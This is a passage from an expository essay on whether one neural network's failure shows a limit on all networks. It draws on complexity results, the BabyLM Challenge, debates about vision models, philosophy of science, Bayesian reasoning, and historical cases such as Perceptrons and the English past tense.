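The difficulty also depends on requiring the transformer to answer in a single pass. When Hahn and Rofin trained one to write down the running parity after each bit, like writing down the order of the cups after each move, the solutions were robust even for strings of about 300 bits. Parity is thus hard for transformers to learn in a single pass, whereas the hidden-subset result applies to every architecture trained with ordinary gradients.

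### Is learning human behaviour intractable?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much more ambitious argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, covering every architecture and every learning method, including those not yet invented. They say they have proved that creating human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow far faster than the complexity of the situations.

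"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can draw as many accurate, unbiased samples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She may use any method to turn these samples into a program, as long as the program fits in her computer's memory. A suitable program is guaranteed to exist, and it may even run quickly.

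The standard for success is very low. If n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, her program has to choose an appropriate behaviour with a probability of at least

|Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the share of possible behaviours that are appropriate in situation s, which is the score expected from random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of n. For example, if one of two possible behaviours is appropriate, n = 100 and the margin is 1/n², a score of 50.01% is enough. Her method also needs to work only with non-negligible probability.

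The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given labelled strings of bits, the task is to decide whether a fast program of limited size predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable if, as is widely believed, no fast randomised algorithm can solve the hardest problems in NP.

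Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could then solve the puzzle quickly by running her method several times on the labelled strings and testing the resulting programs on new strings. A perfect program would have to exist if any of them beat guessing, and almost certainly would not exist if none did. Since the puzzle has no fast solution, her method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations. They attribute impressive results to tests that are not rigorous enough.

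Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the samples show what people do in the story told about the proof, but the proof itself lets them come from any source that a fast program could imitate, including the artificial strings of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on those strings. It would then not solve the puzzle, so there would be no contradiction.

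Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same reasoning would then show that nobody can train a network to classify these photographs, though networks have been doing so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only sources of data that a fast program could imitate. But this restriction doesn't close the gap, because it still allows sources quite unlike people, such as one whose labels come from a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable.

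A better defence is that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour might include functions that no efficient method can learn. Guerzhoy replies that working on paper leaves a record of the intermediate steps, and that learning may become much easier if the data include them, as it does with running parity. People may also use only algorithms that someone has already written down, in which case the data could include the instructions. If a person encodes messages with a secret random key, no other learner, human or machine, can predict the output. So a defender would have to identify something that people can learn from one another and show that no machine could efficiently learn it from the same evidence, which Van Rooij and colleagues have not done.

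They also argue that the theorem underestimates the real difficulty because its conditions are idealised. Some of those conditions do make Dr Ingenia's task easier, but her method must also work on arbitrary data, which makes the task harder. The result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of learning from people.

Guerzhoy has since added an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced beings that use language. If producing such beings were intractable, either the standard conjectures about complexity are false or something astronomically improbable happened. This supports the idea that some process could build a human-like mind in a practical amount of time. It gives less support to the idea that training on recorded behaviour could do so, because evolution did not work from samples of what humans do. Children learn partly from such samples, but they start with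 brains that evolution has shaped.

The theorem still shows that no efficient method can learn from every source of data that a fast program could imitate. Computer scientists have known versions of this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. A successful learner therefore needs inductive biases that suit its task, as convolutional networks have for images, and nobody can assume that more data will make up for the wrong ones. Guerzhoy also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no proof shows that human-level AI is inevitable. But the theorem doesn't show that neural networks lack suitable biases for learning what people do.

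### How much language does a learner need?

People learn to speak from far less language than most language models receive. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized data, use an estimate that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

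If networks needed that much text to learn grammar, it would be a serious objection to the claim that they can learn as people do. The BabyLM Challenge tests this by limiting the training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. On the challenge's tests of grammar, language understanding and generalisation, the winning models in the first round, in 2023, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner combined two training objectives, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones.

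Some of this success came from more computation rather than more efficient learning. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more computation tended to score higher. A model that rereads its text many times is also less like a child who hears a sentence once. For these reasons, the organisers limited training to ten passes through the text in 2025. The best entries in the 100-million-word track still beat the best methods from earlier years, and computation explained less of the difference between entries. Entries with new architectures and training objectives tended to do best. The main tracks have used English, but the 2026 challenge added a multilingual track covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

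These results make it hard to argue that networks as a class need trillions of words to learn grammar, but they don't show that a network can learn everything a child learns. Many of the small models score close to chance on tests of basic knowledge about the world, which children learn partly by seeing and handling things. Adding pictures has not been an easy fix. In 2024, no entry in the track that combined text and images beat the organisers' own baseline models. The comparison with children also favours the models, since their training text includes books and encyclopedia articles as well as speech.

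### Patterns instead of algorithms

A model could have plenty of data and still learn the wrong kind of solution. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that this is what happens to language models. In one example from July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, yet it could explain perfectly how to compare decimals. Zhang concludes that such models complete familiar patterns instead of executing the procedures they describe, and gives three reasons:

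- A model's internal representation of a token blends the many contexts in which it appears, so mathematical symbols do not keep a stable mathematical meaning.
- Feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, cannot carry out exact symbolic operations, whatever their weights.
- The objective of predicting the next token rewards a model for describing a procedure and for giving answers, but doesn't connect the two.

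Of these, only the claim about feed-forward layers is about what networks can represent, and as a general claim it is wrong. A small circuit can compare two decimals of limited length, and the construction by Kratsios and colleagues turns that circuit into an equally exact feed-forward network. A narrower claim is true. A network of rectified linear units cannot multiply two continuously varying numbers exactly, because it computes a piecewise linear function. But this restriction need not matter for language models, because they receive numbers as digits.

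The other two reasons concern what training produces. Some of the evidence in Zhang's paper suggests that the problem is a lack of suitable training data, although Zhang says it is not. In one experiment Zhang describes, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained a small language model on biographies and questions about them. The model answered fewer than 10% of questions about new people correctly, unless the researchers first rewrote, reordered or translated the training text. In another study, a model trained only on generated school mathematics problems developed an internal record of which quantities depended on which others. Zhang regards such orderly mechanisms as artefacts of unusually uniform data, and expects them to disappear when the training text is more varied. If Zhang is right, the same kind of network can learn a procedure from one body of text and fail to learn it from another,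 which suggests that the failure comes from the data rather than the architecture.

Zhang eventually blames the combination of architecture and training, and limits the analysis to pretrained transformers that work without tools or explicit reasoning steps. Within those limits, the diagnosis has some support from studies of arithmetic in language models, which have found rules of thumb spread across many layers rather than one general method. Zhang's claim that written reasoning compensates for the defect rather than curing it is less convincing, because people also need paper for long multiplication, and nobody concludes from this that they are only matching patterns.

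## When does one network's failure count against the whole class?

The hidden-parity result covers every architecture because its proof doesn't depend on any particular one. Few reported failures of neural networks have a proof like that behind them. Usually someone tests one trained network, or a handful, and finds an error that people do not make. Arguments from such an error to a limit on all networks tend to have this form:

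1. People can do a certain task.
2. This trained network cannot do it.
3. Therefore, no neural network can do it.

One network's failure at a task does not show that every network would fail at it. It shows only that some networks can't do the task, which nobody disputes, since a network with random weights can do almost nothing. The dispute is about whether any network can do it. The fully connected network that could not tell stars from moons in new positions failed on images that a convolutional network sorted perfectly.

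An argument from one network's failure to a limit on all networks needs the premise that if any network could do the task, this one could. That premise is plausible only when the failure has a cause that all networks share. The limit on XOR, for instance, applies only to networks with a single weighted sum. A classifier's failure to recognise cows on beaches extends only to other networks trained on similar photographs, whatever their architecture.

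Finding the cause is often hard, for a reason that the physicist Pierre Duhem described in 1906. Scientists need extra assumptions to derive a prediction from a theory, so a failed prediction doesn't reveal which part was wrong. Doerig and colleagues apply Duhem's point to neural networks. If T is the theory, A₁ to Aₙ are the extra assumptions and O is the expected observation, the reasoning is:

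- If T and A₁ to Aₙ are all true, we should observe O.
- We do not observe O.
- So at least one of T and A₁ to Aₙ is false.

Here T might be the claim that networks can learn to recognise objects as people do. The extra assumptions would include that the architecture suits the task, the training images contain the right information, the objective rewards the right behaviour and the test is fair. When a network mistakes a bus for an ostrich, T or at least one of the extra assumptions is wrong, so the mistake alone doesn't refute T.

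### Adversarial examples and what networks can represent

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy gave an early version of this reply in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They called it "somewhat misguided" to criticize deep networks for their vulnerability to adversarial examples, because deep networks, unlike shallow linear models, can at least represent functions that resist small changes to the input.

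A classifier with a single input shows the difference. Suppose it should output 0 when the input is 0 and 1 when the input is 1. The only linear model that does this outputs the input itself, so any change to the input, however small, changes the output. Making the model flat around 0 would mean setting its weight to zero, and then it would give the same answer everywhere. Two rectified linear units avoid the problem:

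g(x) = 2r(x − 0.25) − 2r(x − 0.75)

The output stays at 0 until x reaches 0.25, then rises to 1 at x = 0.75 and stays there. An attacker who can change the input by at most 0.25 cannot change the output at x = 0 or x = 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues added that universal approximation does not guarantee that a training algorithm will find such a function. Standard training rewards a network for labelling the training images correctly but doesn't require it to give slightly altered copies the same label. The training procedure must therefore add this requirement, which they tried to do by training on adversarial examples, with partial success. Their reply is a good defence of what deep networks can represent, but it doesn't settle what people can train them to do.

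### The debate over models of human vision

Vision scientists debated the same inference in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2022 and 2023. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues started the debate with *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), which attacked the common claim that deep networks are the best models of how people recognise objects. They argued that networks account for almost no findings in psychology, though they did not dispute that networks classify photographs well. In 2017, the last year of the ImageNet competition, 29 of the 38 teams scored above 95%.

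Much of the evidence for the claim came from tests of how well networks predict brain activity and behaviour. Brain-Score, a popular collection of such tests, includes recordings from two macaques that looked at thousands of pictures of objects in different sizes, positions and orientations. It averages over these variations to give each network a single score for the recordings, so researchers can't tell from a high score whether the network deals with size or orientation as a macaque does. Bowers and colleagues wanted controlled experiments instead, in which researchers change one property of an image at a time. For example, comparing an observer's responses to photographs and line drawings of the same objects indicates how much the observer relies on shape.

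The philosopher Deborah Mayo describes one such experiment in Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). People and networks learned from labelled examples to classify objects whose category depended on how their parts were arranged. Both did well. The researchers then rearranged the parts, for instance by moving one from above another to below it. People usually put the altered object in a different category, while the networks kept it in the original one. The networks had apparently learned to recognise the parts and ignore the relations between them.

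Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, agreed that networks should explain findings like this and do not yet do so. But they denied that such failures count against artificial neural networks (ANNs) as a class: "Falsifying the entire, highly expressive class of ANN models is impossible." Since networks can approximate practically any process that unfolds over time, they can implement any mechanism a psychologist might propose. Golan and colleagues therefore regard networks as a language for stating hypotheses. Each hypothesis can turn out to be false, and its failure can suggest a better one. For example, the discovery that image classifiers rely heavily on texture led researchers to develop training methods that make classifiers rely more on larger-scale structure.

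They also see an advantage in how easily researchers find faults in networks. A theory stated only in words may make no prediction about a particular photograph, but an image network gives an answer for any photograph, so it has many more chances to be wrong.

Doerig and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, defend networks with ideas from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that scientists work within research programmes, each with a core of assumptions that they do not test directly and a set of surrounding hypotheses that they test and replace. A programme is progressive if it keeps producing new predictions, some of which prove correct, and degenerating if it stops doing so. For Doerig and colleagues, the core is that brain science needs complex models with many interacting parts, and that neural networks are a highly suitable language for them. On this view,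 an adversarial example indicates that current networks lack some mechanism that makes human vision robust, and gives researchers a reason to look for it.

Doerig and colleagues describe one failed hypothesis in the belt. In 2014, networks that classified images more accurately also predicted brain activity better, which suggested that engineers might produce good models of the brain simply by improving accuracy. Newer architectures classify images more accurately but predict brain activity less well. Doerig and colleagues kept the core but concluded that brain scientists need to develop their own networks.

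In their rejoinder, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and Malhotra (2023) said that their critics were answering an argument nobody had made. The original article had recommended several ways forward, beginning with more work on standard networks with different architectures, training and objectives. Bowers and Malhotra pointed out that the brain is itself a neural network, though very unlike current artificial ones. They objected that researchers exaggerate the similarity between networks and people because they rely on uncontrolled tests. Controlled experiments had revealed both productive failures that Golan and colleagues cited, the reliance on texture and the vulnerability to adversarial examples.

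The rejoinder is right about the original article, but some people do draw the wider conclusion. Bowers and Malhotra quote a commentary by Noam Chomsky and three co-authors, who call deep networks "doomed to be largely useless" as models for psychological research on language. Bowers and Golan, however, both accept that a failed network doesn't refute the class. They disagree about how much credit current networks deserve and which experiments would improve them.

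### Is the claim about the class unfalsifiable?

If no failure can refute the class, the claim that some network does what people do may seem empty, because a class that can match any behaviour can't be used to predict which behaviour people will show. For example, if people classified objects by texture and ignored shape, some network would do that too.

One network's failure is hard to count against the whole class partly because "some network can do this task" is an existential claim. Failed networks cannot refute it, just as black ravens cannot refute the claim that there is a white raven somewhere. Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for requiring scientific theories to be falsifiable, accepted that purely existential claims cannot be falsified. One successful network, though, would prove the claim and refute its denial, "no network can do this task". So defenders of networks are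 not being evasive just because failures cannot refute their claim, and they can win the argument by building a network that works. Until they do, they need some other reason to believe that one is possible.

Golan and colleagues answer part of the objection by comparing networks to a language. A bad network model of vision does not refute the use of networks as models, just as a false sentence in English does not refute English. But a true sentence does not confirm English either, so if networks are only a language, their successes do not support the claim that the brain works like a network. Similarly, ancient astronomers described the paths of planets with circles that moved on other circles. Enough circles can reproduce almost any path, so a close fit was poor evidence that planets really move that way.

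Lakatos's standard is more demanding, because it distinguishes a repair that leads to new discoveries from one that only explains away a failed prediction. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. They protected those laws, the core of their theory, by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted position. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers used the same reasoning to propose another unknown planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's path without it.

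A repair to a network should therefore do more than fix the failure that prompted it. If researchers retrain a classifier on images with misleading textures and it then classifies mainly by shape, they have shown that the training works. The repair has achieved something new if the classifier also gets better at recognizing objects in blurred images or line drawings that were not in its training data.

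Lakatos's standard sets no deadline, a well-known weakness that the philosopher Paul Feyerabend pointed out. A programme that seems to be degenerating may recover later, so its supporters can always ask for more time. The standard also works badly if scientists publish successes more readily than failures, and Bowers, in a comment on Mayo's article, gives evidence that they do. Two leading machine-learning conferences rejected a set of psychological tests for vision networks a total of three times. One reviewer objected that the results did not make clear how to improve the networks. If that attitude is common, the published record will make progress look faster than it is.

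A better answer is to limit the claim. No number of failures can refute the claim that some network can learn English grammar. The claim that a network with ordinary gradient training can learn it from 100 million words also needs only one network to succeed, but it is much easier to test because researchers can try a wide range of designs within those limits. Sometimes a mathematical proof can refute a claim about the whole class. The hidden-parity result rules out the idea that ordinary gradient descent can learn every simple rule for which the examples contain enough information. Golan and colleagues are right that nobody can falsify the class by what it can represent, but claims about what training can achieve are easier to refute.

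Whether a failure counts also depends on which claim is being defended. Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, and it beat existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers and colleagues later found that it could often recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. It would also produce a correct response with a reaction time of one millisecond. When they submitted these results to a journal, they were told that the criticism depended on a result that "could change with training data/regime". Bowers fairly answered that another model might succeed, but the published one does not. The digit result is strong evidence against Centaur as a model of human memory, but hardly any against neural networks in general, since it is easy to build one that remembers only seven digits.

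### How much should a failure change our confidence?

One network's failure can be evidence against the whole class without refuting it. Suppose we want to know whether people could train a network to do some task with a practical amount of data and time. For illustration, say that before any tests we think there is a probability of 0.8 that a trainable solution exists. If one exists, a given network has a probability of 0.7 of failing anyway, because its designers may have chosen the wrong architecture or data. If none exists, the network is certain to fail.

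After one failure, Bayes' rule gives

0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.56 / 0.76 ≈ 0.74

Our confidence that a solution exists has fallen only a little, because we expected most networks to fail anyway. If a solution exists and each of ten networks has an independent 0.3 chance of finding it, the probability that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. After ten failures, the same calculation puts our confidence at about 0.10.

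But ten failures may have a single cause. If the networks all learned from the same flawed photographs, and the first failed because of them, the other nine were bound to fail too, whether or not a solution exists. Their failures therefore add no further evidence, and the probability stays at 0.74.

| Evidence | Probability that a trainable solution exists |
|---|---|
| No tests | 0.80 |
| One failure | 0.74 |
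| Four independent failures | 0.49 |
| Ten independent failures | 0.10 |
| Ten failures with one shared cause | 0.74 |
| Ten failures, with an even chance that they are independent or share one cause | 0.59 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since researchers seldom know whether failures are independent. For example, an error common to all 19 networks in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* could come from the photographs they were all trained on, so it should not count as 19 separate pieces of evidence. Researchers would learn more from further tests by varying whatever the failed networks had in common.

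The result also depends on how likely each network was to succeed. If each network has a 0.98 probability of failing even when a solution exists, ten independent failures only reduce our confidence that one exists from 0.80 to 0.77. Failures of networks that are small, poorly suited to the task or trained with little compute are therefore weak evidence. A failure is stronger evidence when the network had a suitable design and plenty of relevant data, and its designers expected it to work.

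These probabilities concern what people can train, and have little bearing on whether suitable weights exist at all.

### Failures that come from the test

Sometimes a network fails because the test prevented it from showing what it had learned. Even a network with the right ability would probably fail such a test, so the result is almost useless as evidence. The distinction between competence and performance matters most in these cases. Firestone borrows a method from psychologists who study infants and animals, which is to find the constraint that might be hiding an ability, remove it and test again.

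Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know things fall or only that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore tried a test that didn't require hand control. They showed babies an object that seemed to float without support, and the babies stared at it for longer than at an object resting on a surface, so they apparently had some expectation about gravity. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers removed that obstacle by raising a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs but still never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn it.

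Firestone applies the same reasoning to image networks and suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- **Give the network human limits.** Networks receive exact pixel values, while people see an image through imperfect eyes. Elsayed and colleagues searched for adversarial changes that would still fool networks after the image had passed through a model of the retina. The changes they found made a cat look more like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it briefly.
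- **Give people the network's limits.** AlexNet labels certain patterns of meaningless noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. It has to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- **Adapt the task to each.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical point, when their accuracy suddenly collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but they were looking at patches chosen for people. With patches chosen for networks, their accuracy collapsed suddenly as well.

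Some of these results still leave a difference between networks and people. In the experiment with noise, agreement above chance is a low standard, and someone who picks "crossword puzzle" as the best of several bad options may not think the picture shows one. But the results do show that the original failures were weaker evidence than they seemed.

Firestone also discusses a study in which Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All nine performed at or near chance. In one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone could find nothing unfair about the test. Blurry eyesight could not explain why people did better, the networks had only two labels to choose from, and even ducklings can manage similar tasks.

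Kim and colleagues wrote of the "fundamental inability" of feedforward networks, whose signals run only forwards, to learn visual relations efficiently and robustly. Firestone limits the conclusion to "these machine-learning implementations", which is more cautious and better supported. The networks had a million examples, so more of the same data would probably not have been enough. But all nine networks were convolutional, so their failures may well count as one. Kim and colleagues suspected that the networks could not separate an image into distinct objects. If that is why they failed, a network that can do so might succeed.

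A claim that a network has hidden competence can become as hard to refute as the claim about the whole class, because a defender can always imagine another constraint on performance. Firestone's method prevents this only if the defender names the constraint and someone removes it. If the failure remains, as it did for Nim, that constraint doesn't explain it.

### Does a failed network support a rival theory?

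Some philosophers and psychologists have used the failures of networks to argue for a different theory of the mind. According to the classical version of the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor developed in the 1960s and 1970s, thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols, much as a digital computer runs a program. In October 2025, Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, examined a family of arguments for this view. They all have the following structure:

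1. The classical theory can explain some mental ability.
2. A certain non-classical architecture cannot explain it.
3. So the classical theory is probably the right explanation.

People have argued from the failure of one kind of network to a limit on the whole class. Their starting points include Minsky and Papert's proof that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR, Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that certain networks cannot combine ideas systematically, and a claim that the strengths of connections between neurons cannot account for animal memory. Piccinini replies that even if one architecture cannot explain an ability, other non-classical architectures might. XOR is a clear example, since adding a hidden layer solves the problem without introducing sentence-like representations.

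Piccinini supports this reply with a point about computability. A brain is finite, so without outside help such as pen and paper, it can compute no more than a very large finite-state machine. Many architectures could give a device that much computing power, including some nobody has thought of yet. A device's behaviour therefore doesn't determine its architecture, and Piccinini concludes that only studying brains can reveal how they are built.

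Defenders of the classical theory can answer that a finite brain limits performance, while a theory of the mind should explain competence. A person with unlimited memory could follow any set of instructions, as a general-purpose computer can. Piccinini accepts this but denies that it favours the classical theory. To be as powerful as a general-purpose computer, a system needs unlimited memory in which to store data and instructions, and the ability to act on those instructions. But it doesn't need to encode anything digitally or keep its memory separate from its processor.

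Piccinini's reply is convincing, although it goes slightly too far in saying that these arguments provide no evidence at all. Ruling out one explanation should raise our confidence in those that remain. Suppose, again for illustration, that we give the classical theory a probability of 0.2, one network architecture 0.3 and all other non-classical architectures 0.5. If we rule out that one network architecture, the classical theory rises to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, but the other architectures rise to about 0.71. To make the classical theory more probable than these alternatives, its defenders would have to show that the same problem affects them too, or find direct evidence for the theory in the brain.

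### The same standard for successes

One network's success at a task proves that some network can do it, no matter how many others fail. But it doesn't show that other networks can do the task, or that the successful one does it the way people do.

Bowers and colleagues illustrate this with a comparison from Guest and Martin: a digital clock can predict perfectly what a mechanical clock will show, although their mechanisms have almost nothing in common. Similarly, in the experiment with rearranged parts, the network matched people well until the researchers changed the arrangement. This match was poor evidence that the network used the same features as people, because a network that used only the parts would have matched people too.

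Mayo's general principle is that results do not support a claim if the test had practically no chance of exposing the claim's flaws. Suppose we think a network is equally likely to use human-like features or a shortcut. On ordinary photographs, it would pass our test with a probability of 0.95 if it used human-like features and 0.90 if it used the shortcut. Passing would raise the probability of human-like features only from 0.50 to 0.51. If we instead chose images on which the shortcut usually gives the wrong answer, so that a network using it would pass with a probability of 0.10, passing would raise the probability of human-like features to 0.90. Such tests are especially important because networks are flexible. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* notes that very different models can seem equally consistent with the same data.

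A network should not get full credit for succeeding with an advantage that people lack, just as it should not lose credit for failing under a handicap that people do not have. Bowers reviewed a dozen or more studies which concluded that the success of language models weakens the case for inborn knowledge of language. In each, he found that the models had some advantage over children, such as far more text, an easier task or a short-term memory of hundreds or thousands of words. The BabyLM results partly address the objection about the amount of text, but not the one about memory, because a model that can consult hundreds of earlier words exactly may learn grammar in a way that no child could.

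## How have past claims that networks cannot do something fared?

Some arguments that infer a limit on all networks from one network's failure are old enough to check against later results. Four well-known ones concern simple geometry, English verbs, new combinations of familiar words, and abstract puzzles. Each began with a real failure, and later networks did much better in every case, though some of the original claims have held up much better than others.

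### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. Newspapers reported that such machines would soon be able to see and even reproduce. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert worked out mathematically what these machines could do.

People often remember the book for XOR, but its main theorems concern a larger device. An image falls on a grid of points, each on or off. A layer of fixed detectors covers the grid, and each detector takes input from at most k points. An output unit computes a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs, using adjustable weights, and compares it with a threshold. Minsky and Papert kept k small because the machine's appeal was that it combined many simple, local observations.

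They proved that this device can compute the parity of n points only if at least one detector examines all n of them. Suppose that some perceptron does compute parity. Rearranging the points never changes the parity, so we can average the perceptron's total over every possible rearrangement and still get the right answers. The averaged total depends only on m, the number of points that are on, and it has the form

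c₀ + c₁m + c₂m² + … + c_k mᵏ

As m rises from 0 to n, the right answer switches n times, so the total must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross the threshold at most k times, so k must be at least n. With two points, for example, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the right answers, but the last term needs a detector that takes both points as input.

Another theorem concerns connectedness, or whether all the points that are on form a single joined-up figure. Here too, k has to grow with the size of the grid. People also find this task difficult, so the result is hardly a contrast with human vision. The book's cover shows intricate figures whose connectedness most people can judge only by tracing the lines.

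These theorems don't cover networks with several layers of trained units. Minsky and Papert knew that enough threshold units in layers could compute any logical function, but they doubted such networks would be useful. In the book, they reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called for research to confirm or reject it. In a 1971 report to funding agencies, they said almost nothing was known about one type of network with a hidden layer, but they believed "it can do little more than can a low order perceptron", meaning one with a small k.

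Many readers treated the proofs and the conjecture as a single result and concluded that neural networks were a dead end. People still blame the book for the decline of neural network research in the 1970s, but Minsky and Papert attributed it to the lack of a learning method better than Rosenblatt's.

In 1986, David Rumelhart and colleagues showed that backpropagation could train hidden layers, and their networks learned XOR and small parity problems. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969. They predicted that gradient descent would fail on large problems because it would get stuck in poor solutions, need enormous weights or take too long. Gradient descent has since trained language models with many billions of weights, so the prediction was wrong in general, though it was right about some problems, such as parity over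 a hidden subset of bits. The 1969 theorems still hold, and the conjecture that failed had never been proved.

### The English past tense

Also in 1986, Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs. They wanted to show that a network could learn both regular forms, such as "walked", and irregular ones, such as "sang", without explicit rules. Kirov and Cotterell describe the network in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018). It could not take in words of different lengths, so Rumelhart and McClelland represented each word by the set of three-sound sequences in it. With # marking the ends of the word, "cat" became #ca, cat and at#. They broke these sequences down into features of the sounds, and each output unit computed a single weighted sum of the features. Like the perceptrons of the 1960s, the network therefore had no trained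 hidden layer.

In 1988, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long critique of the network. They estimated that it ranked the correct past tense highest for only about 67% of verbs. Some of its errors were unlike those of children, such as "ated" for "ate" and "membled" for "mailed". They also showed that its representation of words lost information. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" means "straight" and "algalgal" means "ramrod straight", but both words contain the same three-sound sequences. The representation also missed the similarity between "slit" and "silt", which differ only in the order of two sounds but have no three-sound sequences in common.

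Pinker and Prince proposed that people apply a rule to regular verbs and retrieve irregular forms from memory. They also drew a conclusion about networks in general. According to Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, they traced the failures to "central features of connectionist ideology" and expected them in any neural network. (Connectionism is the use of neural networks as theories of the mind.)

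Kirov and Cotterell tested this prediction with a newer design, the encoder-decoder, in which one recurrent network reads the sounds of a verb in order and another writes the past tense one sound at a time. They trained it on about 80% of a list of 4,039 verbs. On verbs it had not seen, it got 98.9% of the regular ones right and never produced blends like "ated". It got only 28.6% of the unseen irregular verbs right, but all its errors on them were regular forms such as "throwed", which a person who had never heard "threw" would probably say too. Pinker and Prince had also objected that a separate network for each verb form could not learn the sound patterns that the forms share. Kirov and Cotterell trained one network on four forms together, and it learned the past tense faster than a network trained on that form alone.

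So not every neural network had these failures. But Kirov and Cotterell also suggested that the new network behaved like people, and that claim has held up less well. Their evidence came from an experiment in which people gave past tenses for invented verbs. For "rife", some might say "rifed" and others "rofe". The rank correlation between the network's probabilities for such forms and people's choices was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. A rule-based program by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes, who had run the experiment, scored 0.35 and 0.36.

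These figures came from a single trained network. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained the same design 20 times from different random starting weights. Every network learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the correlations with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. When they treated 50 networks as 50 participants and pooled their answers, the correlations were 0.45 for regular forms and 0.19 for irregular ones. The rule-based program fitted the human data best in six of eight comparisons.

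They also found that the networks matched people best early in training. After ten passes through the data, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.50, but the networks got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right. With further training, the networks learned the real irregular verbs, but their guesses about invented verbs became less like people's.

Transformers still don't inflect invented verbs the way people do. Ma and Gao's models got at least 93% of new regular verbs right when trained on the full list, but their answers on invented verbs correlated only weakly with people's. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) tested five transformer designs on Spanish verbs such as "poner" (to put). The "I" form of this verb, "pongo", shares an unusual stem with all the subjunctive forms,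 such as "ponga", while the other present-tense forms have the regular stem, as in "pones" (you put). In an earlier experiment with invented verbs, Spanish speakers had extended the unusual stem more readily to the "I" form than to the subjunctive. The three best designs extended it across the subjunctive but not to the "I" form, and none of the five matched people.

These five failures are limited evidence against networks in general, because all five designs were variants of one small transformer and each learned from just 232 verbs at a time, all in the present tense. Adult speakers know thousands of verbs and have heard them in every tense. The part of Pinker and Prince's claim that still stands is that nobody has yet trained one of these small networks to handle unfamiliar verbs as people do. Their specific criticisms were sound, and the newer design succeeded partly because it dropped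 the representation they had criticized.

### Recombining familiar parts

In 1988, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the most influential argument against connectionism. They observed that people who have certain abilities also have closely related ones. For example, anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". They called this property systematicity. If the mind represents a sentence as symbols in a structure, such as introduced(Ann, Bill, Claire), systematicity follows naturally, because the same symbols can fill the places in a different order. A network need not represent the three people separately, so it might handle one sentence and fail on the other.

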